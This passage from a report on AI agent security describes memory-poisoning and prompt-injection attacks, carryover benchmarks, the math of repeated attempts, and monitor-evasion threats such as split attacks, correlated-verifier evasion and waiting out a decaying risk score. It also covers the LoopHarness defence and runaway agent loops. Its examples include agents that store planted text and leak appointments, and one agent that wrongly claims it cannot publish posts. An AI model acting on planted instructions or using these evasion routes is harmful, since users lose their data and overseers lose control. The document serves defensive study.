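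Working step by step may also make a model less likely to refuse. In another experiment in the survey, Chiang and colleagues gave malicious requests to a web agent built on GPT-4o. The agent clearly refused 93.3% of them when the developers put the goal in its standing instructions, and 73.3% when it also generated its actions one at a time. The survey suggests this is because the model judges each step separately and never assesses their combined purpose. The model is old and the malicious requests came from the user, so the result is only indirect evidence about planted text.

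### Storage in memory and scheduled tasks

Early work on memory poisoning, such as AgentPoison (2024), assumed that the attacker could place records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. A later attack, MINJA, needed only ordinary queries. These led the agent to store malicious records, which it later retrieved for another user. Shahriar and colleagues report average success rates of 62.6% for AgentPoison, measured through to the agent's final action, and 76.8% for MINJA.

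Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, study an attacker with less access, who plants text in an email, document or web page and then disappears. The agent itself must copy the text into storage. They call these *carryover attacks*, and their benchmark, CarryoverBench, divides what the model reads at step t into five parts:

Iₜ = [p, Cₜ, Mₜ, Hₜ, Oₜ]

Here p is the standing instructions, Cₜ the conversation in the current session, Mₜ the long-term memory, Hₜ the scheduled tasks and Oₜ the latest tool result. A session consists of one or more runs. When a session ends, Cₜ and Oₜ disappear, so an attack can reach a later session only through Mₜ or Hₜ. The calendar agent's notes file is part of Mₜ. The agent has no scheduled tasks, but an agent that sent a summary every Monday would have one.

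The benchmark contains 101 attack tasks in 12 areas such as email, banking and travel booking. In 35 of them the harm occurs in the same session, in 30 it comes through scheduled tasks, and in 36 it comes through memory. The researchers ran five models in nanobot, an open-source agent program. Nanobot puts the memory file into the context at every turn and, by default, wakes the agent every half hour to carry out the tasks in a schedule file.

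For the attacks that use storage, a session in which the agent met the planted text came first, followed by five fresh sessions on the same files. The researchers measured planting and triggering separately, because both must happen for the attack to succeed:

P(success) = P(plant) × P(trigger | plant)

The table shows how often the agent stored the planted text and how often it acted on that text in the first and fifth later sessions, as percentages of all tasks of each kind.

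| Model | Schedule: planted | First session | Fifth session | Memory: planted | First session | Fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

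Models differed far more in whether they stored the text than in whether they acted on it afterwards. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacker's main obstacle is getting the text stored, and that stored text remains effective over five sessions. This stability is unsurprising, because the file stays the same and each session begins from nearly the same input. For the most resistant models, though, the figures are based on very few cases. GPT-5.4 stored one scheduled task out of 30 and three memory notes out of 36, so its trigger rate of nearly 100% comes from only four cases.

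Some attacks through storage succeeded more often than attacks within one session. Against GLM-5, 40% of the attacks that used the schedule succeeded, compared with 34.3% of the same-session attacks. For Qwen3, the figures were 83.3% and 57.1%. Against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9% of the same-session attacks succeeded, and the storage attacks succeeded less often.

Nanobot's design probably raises the trigger rates, because it instructs the model to apply saved preferences without confirmation and to carry out scheduled tasks exactly as written. A program that presented the same files as background information might produce different results.

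The rates for memory also depend on what the user asks next. In the main test, the later request suited the planted note. In a further experiment with GLM-5 and Qwen3, the researchers varied it:

| Later request | GLM-5, notes acted on | Qwen3, notes acted on |
|---|---|---|
| The original request again | 4 of 6 | 16 of 28 |
| The same request in other words | 5 of 6 | 15 of 28 |
| A different request in the same area | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
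| An unrelated request | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

Xu and colleagues therefore treat their trigger rates for memory as an upper limit for users who make varied requests. That is less reassuring for the calendar agent, because it does one job and almost every run resembles the one in which the attacker planted the note. Scheduled tasks do not depend on the user's requests.

The researchers tested three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3:

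- **Safety principles in the standing instructions.** Claude stopped storing planted text altogether, and GLM-5 almost did. But Claude's score on ordinary tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%, and with Qwen3 the success of memory attacks rose from 52.8% to 72.2%.
- **Permission to inspect and edit the stored files.** Agents stored less planted text, but in the five later sessions they never chose to change or delete a suspicious entry.
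- **A wrapper that marks stored text as untrusted.** Overall success fell from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3, with no loss on ordinary tasks.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the agent planting malicious text in storage less often. Once the text was stored, the defences made little difference to whether the agent acted on it, although for Claude with the wrapper this rests on only two planted notes. Xu and colleagues explain that all three defences reach the model as text in the same context as the planted note, so they have to compete with it. They suggest controls outside the model, such as holding back changes to stored files or limiting where the agent can send data, but did not test them.

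GLM-5 was the least likely to act on a stored note because it hesitated to send data to unfamiliar addresses, not because it recognised the attack. In one case, both the attack and the user's task failed because GLM-5 replied that it could not publish social media posts, although it had published some in the previous session.

When Xu and colleagues moved the memory attacks to Hermes, a second agent program, the success rate fell from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude and from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3. Hermes has a scanner for malicious memory entries, but it matched none of the 89 attack files. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the models themselves, which Hermes seemed to make more cautious.

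*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a calendar case similar to Thursday's run. The agent stores a rule to invite an outside account to new events, and an ordinary request to create an event later activates it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compares five memory systems over 155 series of sessions and finds that the success of poisoning varies substantially between them. A developer's choice of how the agent stores and retrieves notes therefore affects the agent's security.

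*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers whether anyone would notice that an agent's memory had been corrupted. In its example, an imported note leads an agent to remember the wrong recipient for expense payments. Someone removes the note, but when the user later asks for a routine expense summary, the agent produces a complete one that names the recipient the attacker chose.

Across four combinations of agent and model, stored rules from outside content changed 59% to 76% of the later decisions they targeted. In 56% of cases, on average, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and behaved normally throughout. A monitor that only checks for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss these cases.

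Those percentages cover only cases where the agent had already stored the rule. The researchers also made storage more likely by explicitly asking the agent to adopt a working convention and allowing one follow-up request if it did not. The percentages therefore measure a stored rule's influence, not how often an agent would store one unprompted.

The benchmark also classifies cases by whether the person harmed is the user, the workspace owner, or an outsider. In Thursday's run, the leaked budget details may matter more to the other participants than to the user whose agent sent them.

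### Which parts of the loop researchers have attacked

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on agent security and divided the loop into eight stages. For 78 papers about attacks, they could identify the stage where the failure appeared.

| Stage | What happens | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent interprets the request and its instructions | 6 |
| Retrieval | It looks up information in memory or documents | 5 |
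| Reasoning | It forms intermediate judgements | 54 |
| Planning | It divides the goal into tasks | 7 |
| Action selection | It chooses a tool call | 41 |
| Execution | It carries out the call | 9 |
| Observation | It reads the result | 5 |
| Reflection | It evaluates its own output or reasoning | 0 |

The numbers add up to 127 because one attack can produce failures at several stages. The survey records entry points separately because they often differ from the stages where failures occur. A memory attack, for example, may enter through a query, show up at retrieval and change the choice of action several turns later. In the calendar agent, Monday's planted text entered through an observation, and the harm came from the choice of recipient and content.

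These counts measure how much attention researchers have paid to each stage. They don't measure risk, which depends on how often attackers can reach a stage, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. Only five papers fall under retrieval, yet the AgentPoison attack succeeded in most of its tests while poisoning fewer than 1% of the stored entries.

Shahriar and colleagues could identify the entry point in 74 papers, and 56.8% of those involved the user's message or the standing instructions. They suggest that this is partly because these entry points are convenient to test, since the experiments need no tools, memory or second agent. Only one of the 25 papers in their collection that measured vulnerabilities tested persistent memory.

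The survey's count of zero for reflection also depends partly on how it classifies attacks. Zhou and Wang changed the tone of retrieved text so that agents either checked their work excessively, using up to 194% more tokens (the units of text a model processes), or stopped checking too soon. The survey describes this as an attack on self-correction but counts it under reasoning. Many simple agents also have no reflection stage to attack.

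A developer might have the calendar agent's model review each email before sending it. On Thursday, the planted note would still be in the context during the review, and the model could approve the extra recipient because the note calls for it.

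## How much does repetition raise the chance of a successful attack?

The supplier review attack might fail on Monday because the model ignores the request in the description or a filter removes it. But the invitation stays in the calendar, the agent reads it again whenever it lists events, and the attacker can send more invitations. Even a defence that usually works therefore faces many attempts, and a single failure can leak the user's appointments.

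### The compounding formula

Suppose an attack succeeds in any one attacked run with probability ε, so it fails with probability 1 − ε. If the runs are independent, the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others, and the chance that the attack fails in all N runs is (1 − ε)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(N) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If a defence stops 95% of attacks (ε = 0.05), the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 22.6% after five attacked runs, 48.7% after 13 and 51.2% after 14. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the number of runs needed for that chance to exceed 50% from 14 to 28.

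N can count steps, runs or attempts, but ε must refer to the same unit. If a tester reports that 5% of runs end in a successful attack, that figure already covers every step in a run, so setting N to the number of steps would count the attack's chances twice. Only attacked runs count towards N. If the calendar agent runs 20 times a week and reads an attacker's text in two of those runs, then after seven weeks it has completed 140 runs, but N is 14.

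An attempt starts with something the attacker does, so an attacker who sends one invitation has made one attempt, even if the agent reads it in 14 runs. Most published tests count attempts, each starting from a fresh copy of the same task. Their figures therefore don't directly measure the risk from one invitation that stays in a calendar across many runs.

### When the attempts are not independent

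The chance of at least one success in three attempts is always

P(3) = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)

where ε₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds if the first has failed, and ε₃ is the chance that the third succeeds if the first two have failed. Longer series follow the same pattern. The compounding formula is the special case in which these chances are all equal to ε. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, an August 2026 paper on agents that run unattended, point out that the formula gives a lower limit whenever each chance is at least ε, whatever happened earlier. What matters, then, is how a failed attempt changes the odds for the next one.

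Suppose a guardrail always misses 5% of the kinds of attack and always stops the rest. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, whether they make one attempt or a thousand, because every attempt has the same result as the first. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own use of the formula, calling a constant ε "empirically wrong" for a deterministic guardrail, which blocks the same text on every retry. But if the attacker tries a new, randomly chosen kind each time, each attempt has about a 5% chance of success and the formula applies.

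An attacker who learns from refusals can do better than the formula. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the eighth attempt, rather than the fourteenth with a constant 5%.

There is evidence that attacks succeed more often when they are developed for a specific model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. Human testers then developed new attacks for this model on one set of office tasks and tried them on others, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Developing such attacks can also be automated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained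 by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

Repeated attempts also carry a risk for the attacker, because someone may notice a failed one. Suppose each failed attempt has probability d of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

ε / (ε + d − εd)

With ε = 0.05 and d = 0.1, this is 34.5%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Without detection, it would approach 100% with repeated attempts. The calculation assumes that the defender remembers the alert. If the program discards it at the end of the run, the attacker can continue.

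### Measured success by number of attempts

The table compares published results with what the formula predicts from the success rate on a single attempt.

| Model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success within all attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
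| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The first row is from CAISI, whose five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards around the model reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. The last three rows are from the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on its tests of the model.

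Repetition raised the success rate in every row, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because success rates differ widely between tasks. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on one task and never on another, for an average of 5%. After 14 attempts on each, the chance of at least one success is 77.1% on the first task and zero on the second. That averages 38.6%, whereas the formula gives 51.2% for the average rate. Whenever tasks differ in this way, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the chance of success.

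Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on computer tasks are an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks. When the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were on one task, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time, whereas the formula would predict at least one success on about nine tasks. In a similar test on coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once on 13 of the 40 tasks, compared with the formula's prediction of about 27. Even when the average success rate is low, attacks on one task may therefore succeed often enough to be worth repeating.

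The coding and computer tests favour the attacker in some respects. The attacker had practised on the same tasks with earlier models, and Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection if they keep trying. The 15-attempt results come from a different test, which uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. That test grew out of a public competition in which, according to CAISI, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Because the attacks are fixed, the test does not measure what an attacker could learn from Opus 5's refusals. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and it tested its own models without extra safeguards but its competitors' models as the public could use them.

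In late 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of independent test results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the chance of a successful prompt injection within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that anyone can download. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 94.3% chance over 15 attempts would mean about a 17% chance on each. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the 15 attacks were all different, so the figures measure how well a model resists varied attacks, not the effect of repeating the same one.

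Even the lowest of these rates can produce many successful attacks at scale. An attacker who sends an invitation to 10,000 users can expect 20 successes if each attempt has a 0.2% chance of working. The expected number is Nε whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence affects only how the successes cluster, so one wording might fail on every user while another works on hundreds.

### Defences that forget between runs

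Wu and colleagues study an outer loop in which an agent starts from one goal, finds work, does it, checks the outcome, stores what it learned and decides whether to continue. They call each round an *iteration*, which can contain several runs but usually contains one in their tests.

Many defences adjust to danger during a run, for example by counting recent violations, applying stricter checks after a suspicious tool result, or withdrawing a permission. These adjustments are reset when the run ends. Wu and colleagues call this *per-trajectory reset* and say that every single-run defence they know of has it. If a filter catches the planted text on Monday and the program tightens its checks, Tuesday's run still starts with the normal checks. The invitation and the notes file are still there, so the attacker's progress accumulates in storage.

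They number the threats that this creates T7 to T11, continuing from six threats within a single run that earlier work had listed.

| Threat | What the attacker does | In the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| T7: discovery poisoning | Places a malicious item among the agent's pending work, with a false claim about its source | An invitation claims to come from the user's own assistant. |
| T8: cross-iteration grooming | Resubmits rejected work until the agent accepts it, or divides an attack into pieces that look harmless | One invitation gives an address to remember, and a later one asks for the week's appointments to go to "the usual address". |
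| T9: self-feeding memory poisoning | Gets the agent to store untrusted text as a trusted rule | The agent writes the note about adding the organiser to moved meetings. |
| T10: correlated-verifier evasion | Writes text that misleads both the agent and the model that checks it | A description persuades the agent to send an email and persuades the checking model that the email is routine. |
| T11: runaway, halt evasion and goal drift | Widens the task gradually, resubmits finished work or keeps the agent from stopping | An organiser keeps asking for a meeting to move after the agent has already moved it. |

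The previous section followed one T9 attack from Monday's invitation to Thursday's email. Here, T11 covers only loops that an attacker causes to run out of control, although this can also happen by accident.

T10 involves an assumption of independence that favours the defender. If 10% of attacks succeed against the agent and a checking model misses 10%, only 1% get past both, provided they fail independently. If the checker is a copy of the agent's model, it may fail on the same attacks, and then up to 10% get past both. Wu and colleagues therefore require the stronger of their two checkers to be a different model from the one that does the work.

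### Attacks that produce identical observations

Their main theoretical result concerns attacks split into pieces. Suppose Bob sends the calendar agent two invitations a week apart. The first gives an address for schedules, and the second asks the agent to send his team's appointments there. Then suppose an attacker sends the same two invitations under Bob's name. A monitor reads the agent's context and tool calls in each run, but the context identifies the sender only as "Bob". If the monitor reads exactly the same things in both cases, it must treat both cases the same way.

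To state this generally, let Vᵢ be everything the monitor receives in iteration i, including any stored notes that the program puts in the context. Suppose the whole sequence V₁, V₂, …, V_N is *statistically identical* under attack and in ordinary use, meaning that every possible sequence is equally likely in both. The monitor's alarm depends only on that sequence and perhaps on some random choices of its own. The probability of at least one alarm is therefore the same in both cases:

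true-positive rate = false-positive rate

To catch 95% of these attacks, the monitor would also have to raise an alarm in 95% of ordinary cases. A larger or more intelligent model can't improve on this, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. Keeping a record of everything the monitor has read doesn't help either, since the records would also be the same in both cases.

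The defender needs evidence from another source. In this example, the mail server may record which account sent each invitation. If the program keeps that record, a rule that compares it with Bob's real account can separate the two cases perfectly. The check must happen before the agent sends the email, because detecting the attack afterwards doesn't get the appointments back.

The mathematics is simple, but how much the result matters in practice depends on how often attacks meet its condition. Wu and colleagues note that resetting a defence after each run does not make the observations identical. They also don't claim that their own test of an attack split into pieces meets the condition, because the pieces may be visible together when the agent uses them. Many real attacks leave differences in the text. The result is most useful when a monitor keeps failing, since recording the source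 of each item may then help more than a better model.

### Waiting out a decaying risk score

An obvious repair is to carry a risk score from one run to the next and let it shrink gradually, so that one false alarm doesn't restrict the agent forever. Suppose the agent may send email to outsiders only when the score is below 0.3. A suspicious invitation raises the score to 0.9, and each later run without new evidence multiplies it by 0.8. The score then falls as follows:

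0.9 → 0.72 → 0.576 → 0.461 → 0.369 → 0.295

After five runs it is below the threshold, and the agent may send email to outsiders again. The attacker only has to wait. In general, if the score starts at ρ, shrinks by a factor of γ per run and must fall below θ, the number of runs is

k* = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the example, log 3 / log 1.25 is about 4.92, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. A developer can lengthen the wait by choosing a slower decay. With γ = 0.99 it becomes 110 runs, but it is still fixed, however long the agent stays in service. Wu and colleagues conclude that decay only delays a patient attacker.

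Their alternative is a score that sometimes stops shrinking:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢ Ξᵢ₋₁)

Here Ξᵢ is the score after iteration i, rᵢ is the risk from evidence of attack found in that iteration, and γᵢ is the factor that multiplies the previous score. Normally γᵢ is less than 1. Once the loop breaks any of a set of fixed rules, γᵢ becomes 1 and stays there, so the score can rise but not fall. Wu and colleagues call this a *latch*. The rules cover events such as the return of a rejected item, a change to stored memory from outside the program, or a false claim about an item's source.

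If a model finds an invitation suspicious but the invitation breaks no rule, the latch is not set. The score decays as before, and the attacker can wait for it to fall. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding the listed rules is therefore an attacker's main way around the latch. They also exclude from the score how serious an action is and how uncertain a checker is. Otherwise, the agent could be restricted because a user asked for several legitimate deletions.

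### LoopHarness and its bound on damage

The latch is part of LoopHarness, a program that surrounds the agent and whatever defences operate within each run. It has five parts, whose state lasts from one iteration to the next:

- An intake monitor checks each new piece of work against the agent's permitted scope, compares its claimed source with the channel it came through, and rejects work that returns without a newer authorisation.
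- The risk score carries evidence of attack forward.
- A memory guard attaches a cryptographic code to each stored entry, so that it can detect later changes, and it prevents untrusted entries from becoming trusted without a signed authorisation.
- A stopping arbiter compares what the agent claims with what its tools did, using fixed rules and at most one call to a checking model per iteration. If it detects an attack, the loop halts.
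- A governor counts suspect irreversible actions, reduces the agent's permissions as the risk score rises, and halts the loop when a limit is reached.

An *irreversible action* is a completed tool call that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how many of these an attacker can expect to obtain:

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ

- U is the number of unauthorised irreversible actions over the whole series of N iterations, and E[U] is its expected value.
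- B is the governor's budget. It counts irreversible actions that break the fixed authorisation rules or that come with evidence of attack, and it halts the loop when the count reaches B.
- m is the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one iteration.
- δ is the smallest probability, in any circumstances, that the arbiter detects an iteration containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules allow.

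The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that break the rules. At the governor's last check before it halts the loop, the count is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can happen before the next check. This part doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it holds even if the attacker controls the checking model.

The remaining term, m/δ, covers actions that the rules allow but the operator did not intend. When an iteration contains such an action, the arbiter catches it with probability at least δ, so the expected number of these iterations, including the one it catches, is at most 1/δ. Each contains at most m actions, so the expected number of unintended actions is at most m/δ. The calendar agent's email to the supplier review's organiser would be one of these actions if the developer's rules let the agent send a participant anything in the calendar.

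With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8 actions. With δ = 0.05, it is 44. The limit does not depend on the number of iterations, N, so it may be of little use for a short series. For example, an agent without LoopHarness that took one unauthorised action in 5% of iterations would need 160 iterations to reach an expected total of eight.

The bound also doesn't account for how harmful each action is. In the supplier review attack, all the harm comes from one email containing the week's appointments, which the limit would allow. The whole last term depends on δ, a minimum that no experiment can establish because it must hold against every attack, including ones nobody has tried.

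### Tests of LoopHarness

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of simulated environments for agents. They built ten-iteration series from each task and created five attacks that appear in the loop's records, not in the task's text. This gave 1,000 attacked series for each version of the system. Attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of series with the five baselines, which ranged from no defence to an audit after the loop ended. With LoopHarness, attacks succeeded in 0.1% of series, and the agent completed 96.9% of the corresponding tasks when there was no attack.

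They then removed one part at a time. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Part removed | With every part | Without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected work returns with an old authorisation | Intake monitor | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Someone alters stored state after a crash | Memory guard | 0.0 | 96.0 |
| A claimed outcome contradicts the tool record | Stopping arbiter | 0.0 | 97.5 |
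| A risky task arrives after a quiet period | Risk score | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| A finished task returns | Governor | 0.5 | 97.0 |

They had predicted that each removal would affect only one attack. But without the governor, the attack that waits for a quiet period also succeeded 97.0% of the time, because the risk score has no effect unless the governor acts on it.

A closer test of waiting matched the formula. The score started at 0.8, was multiplied by 0.7 at each iteration and had to fall below 0.5, which should take two iterations. After one iteration, the score was 0.56 and no attack succeeded. After two, it was 0.392 and 97.0% of attacks succeeded. With the latch, no attack succeeded after one, two or four iterations.

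The contrast between 97.6% and 0.1% is less impressive than it looks. Each attacked task differs from its harmless counterpart only in a record, such as the date of an authorisation. An agent that can't use that record will complete both versions, and completing the attacked one counts as a successful attack. The undefended agent completed 97.4% of the harmless tasks and 97.6% of the attacked ones, so its attack score mostly reflects how often it completes tasks. Wu and colleagues also designed each attack to break a rule that one part of LoopHarness enforces. The results therefore show that the rules work as written and that defences without access to the records can't replace them, but not how LoopHarness would perform against attacks designed by someone else.

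Another set of attacks left evidence within the runs, so ordinary defences had a chance of stopping them. Those defences alone let through 2.9% of attacks in series of five iterations, 6.2% in series of ten and 6.2% in series of twenty, while LoopHarness let none through. Applying the compounding formula to the first figure would give 5.7% for ten iterations and 11.1% for twenty. The rate did not rise after ten iterations because every success in the series of twenty came in the third or eighth iteration.

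Wu and colleagues also tried 18 variants of these attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence. None achieved its final goal, but LoopHarness stopped only 50.8% of the most effective variant's attempts along the way. They warn that this percentage is not an estimate of δ. All the results come from one random seed and one assignment of models. A DeepSeek model did the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the arbiter's checker.

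The latch can keep the agent from finishing its tasks, an effect the main results don't include. In one test, the attacker tried only to set the latch, and afterwards the agent finished all its tasks in 0.0% of the series. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the latch. Wu and colleagues say a real system would need one, with proof of who approved the clearance and limits on what it covers. Without one, a stranger who knew the rules could stop the calendar agent with a single forged invitation.

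## How can an agent loop cause harm when nobody is attacking it?

The calendar agent starts a run after each edit to the user's calendar. Suppose the program around the model can't distinguish the agent's edits from the user's, and Bob has a similar agent. The user's agent moves their meeting from noon to three o'clock because noon clashes with the user's medical appointment. Three o'clock clashes with something in Bob's afternoon, so his agent moves the meeting back to noon, and the user's agent moves it again. The two agents can continue like this all night, emailing the participants after every move, even though neither has read malicious text or made an unreasonable decision.

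### Loops that do not stop

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this kind of failure an *infinite agentic loop*. They define it as a feedback path in an agent that repeatedly triggers costly actions, such as model calls, tool calls and runs of other agents, or keeps adding to stored text, without an effective limit on the repetition. Even if the loop usually ends by itself, it counts as a failure because nothing guarantees that it will.

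One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project that calls a model that can search the web. The code repeats the call as long as the model's output includes another search request, and each request lengthens the model's next input. Only the model's output can end the loop. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on retries.

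A fixed limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a program allows an agent ten turns, then asks a second model to assess the result and restarts the agent if it falls short. The limit applies only within each attempt, so the program can restart the agent indefinitely. Hou and colleagues therefore check *bound coverage*, which is whether a limit constrains the path that repeats. A limit of ten steps per run would not end the dispute over Bob's meeting, because each run takes only three. A limit on how often one event may move in a day would end it.

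Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for uncovered paths by reading a project's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common vocabulary of loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored text, limits and exits. This is necessary because the software libraries for building agents express the same behaviour in different ways.
2. It connects these items in a graph, including connections that the library makes when the program runs. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and leave the library to call it later.
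3. It finds groups of items in which each can lead to every other, since any such group could repeat. It keeps the groups that an agent can reach and that contain a costly action or growing text.
4. It identifies what decides whether each path continues, such as a counter, the model's output, a tool result or an error, and checks whether any limit covers the path.
5. A language model removes candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

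Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 code repositories. It found 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects. The remaining six did have effective limits, but in places that the tool could not connect to the loop. The confirmed failures fall into six groups:

| Repeated path without an effective limit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
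| Calling tools for as long as the model requests them | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 |
| Restarting or delegating to an agent, or acting on an evaluator's feedback | 5 |

IAL-Scan's precision was 91.9% (68 out of 74), but precision doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed. To look for missed cases, the researchers gave 264 of the projects to a coding agent and to a language model that read files one at a time. They reviewed the 239 places that only these two had flagged and found seven more failures. IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known failures, or 91%.

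That figure probably overstates the tool's performance. The 264 projects were the ones in which the tool had already found a candidate, so nobody searched the other 6,285 for missed loops. The coding agent also ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects, and the language model read fewer than half of the files. When the researchers repeated the analysis twice, the filtering model kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed failures the first time and 60 the second.

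The reviewers confirmed these failures by reading code, so the study doesn't show how often such loops run out of control in use. It also excludes loops in which an agent keeps working without making progress, unless this is apparent from the code. The dispute over Bob's meeting would be hard to find with this method, because the loop runs through two programs and a calendar service, and neither program's code contains all of it.

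### What a long run costs

In 65 of the 68 confirmed failures, Hou and colleagues identified runaway spending on model calls as a possible result. Within one run, the amount of text that the model reads grows faster than the number of steps, because it reads the whole context again each time. If the context starts at c tokens and grows by g tokens per step, the total read over n steps is

T(n) = nc + g × n(n − 1)/2

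With c = 2,000 and g = 1,000, the first step reads 2,000 tokens and the hundredth reads 101,000.

| Steps | Tokens read at the last step | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 1,325,000 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 |
| 200 | 201,000 | 20,300,000 |

Ten times as many steps require about 79 times as much reading. Limiting steps therefore also limits cost, but only loosely, since raising the limit from 100 to 200 almost quadruples the worst case. The growth slows if the program deletes or summarises old results. Otherwise the context eventually exceeds what the model can read, which Hou and colleagues considered possible in 19 of the failures.

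Costs add up differently in the outer loop. Each run in the dispute over Bob's meeting starts with a fresh context and reads 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 9,000 tokens, so 1,000 runs read 9 million. The bill is modest, but the runs also send 1,000 rounds of email, which do more harm. A budget that limits only tokens might not stop those emails.

### Errors that feed on themselves

An agent that stops on time can still build on its own mistakes. Let x(k) be the size of the error in the agent's work after step k. Suppose a fraction a of the existing error carries over to the next step and each step adds a new error e:

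x(k + 1) = a x(k) + e

If a is below 1, each step corrects part of the old error. If a is above 1, the old error grows by itself. The results for e = 1, starting without any error, are:

| a | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | just under 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 209.3 |

With a = 0.8, the error stays below 5 however long the run, because at 5 each step would remove as much error as it adds. In general, the ceiling is e/(1 − a). The new error per step is the same in all three rows, so an engineer who measured only how often the agent makes a new mistake would see no difference between them.

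For the calendar agent, calling `list_events` at the start of each run lowers a, because the result can correct a mistaken belief about when a meeting is. An agent that relied on its notes for meeting times would carry the mistake forward. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats a loop as a rule that turns each output into the next input. It reports that the wording of the prompt determines whether successive outputs settle down or drift apart. A loop that settles down can still settle on a wrong answer.

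*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's errors lead to further errors. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

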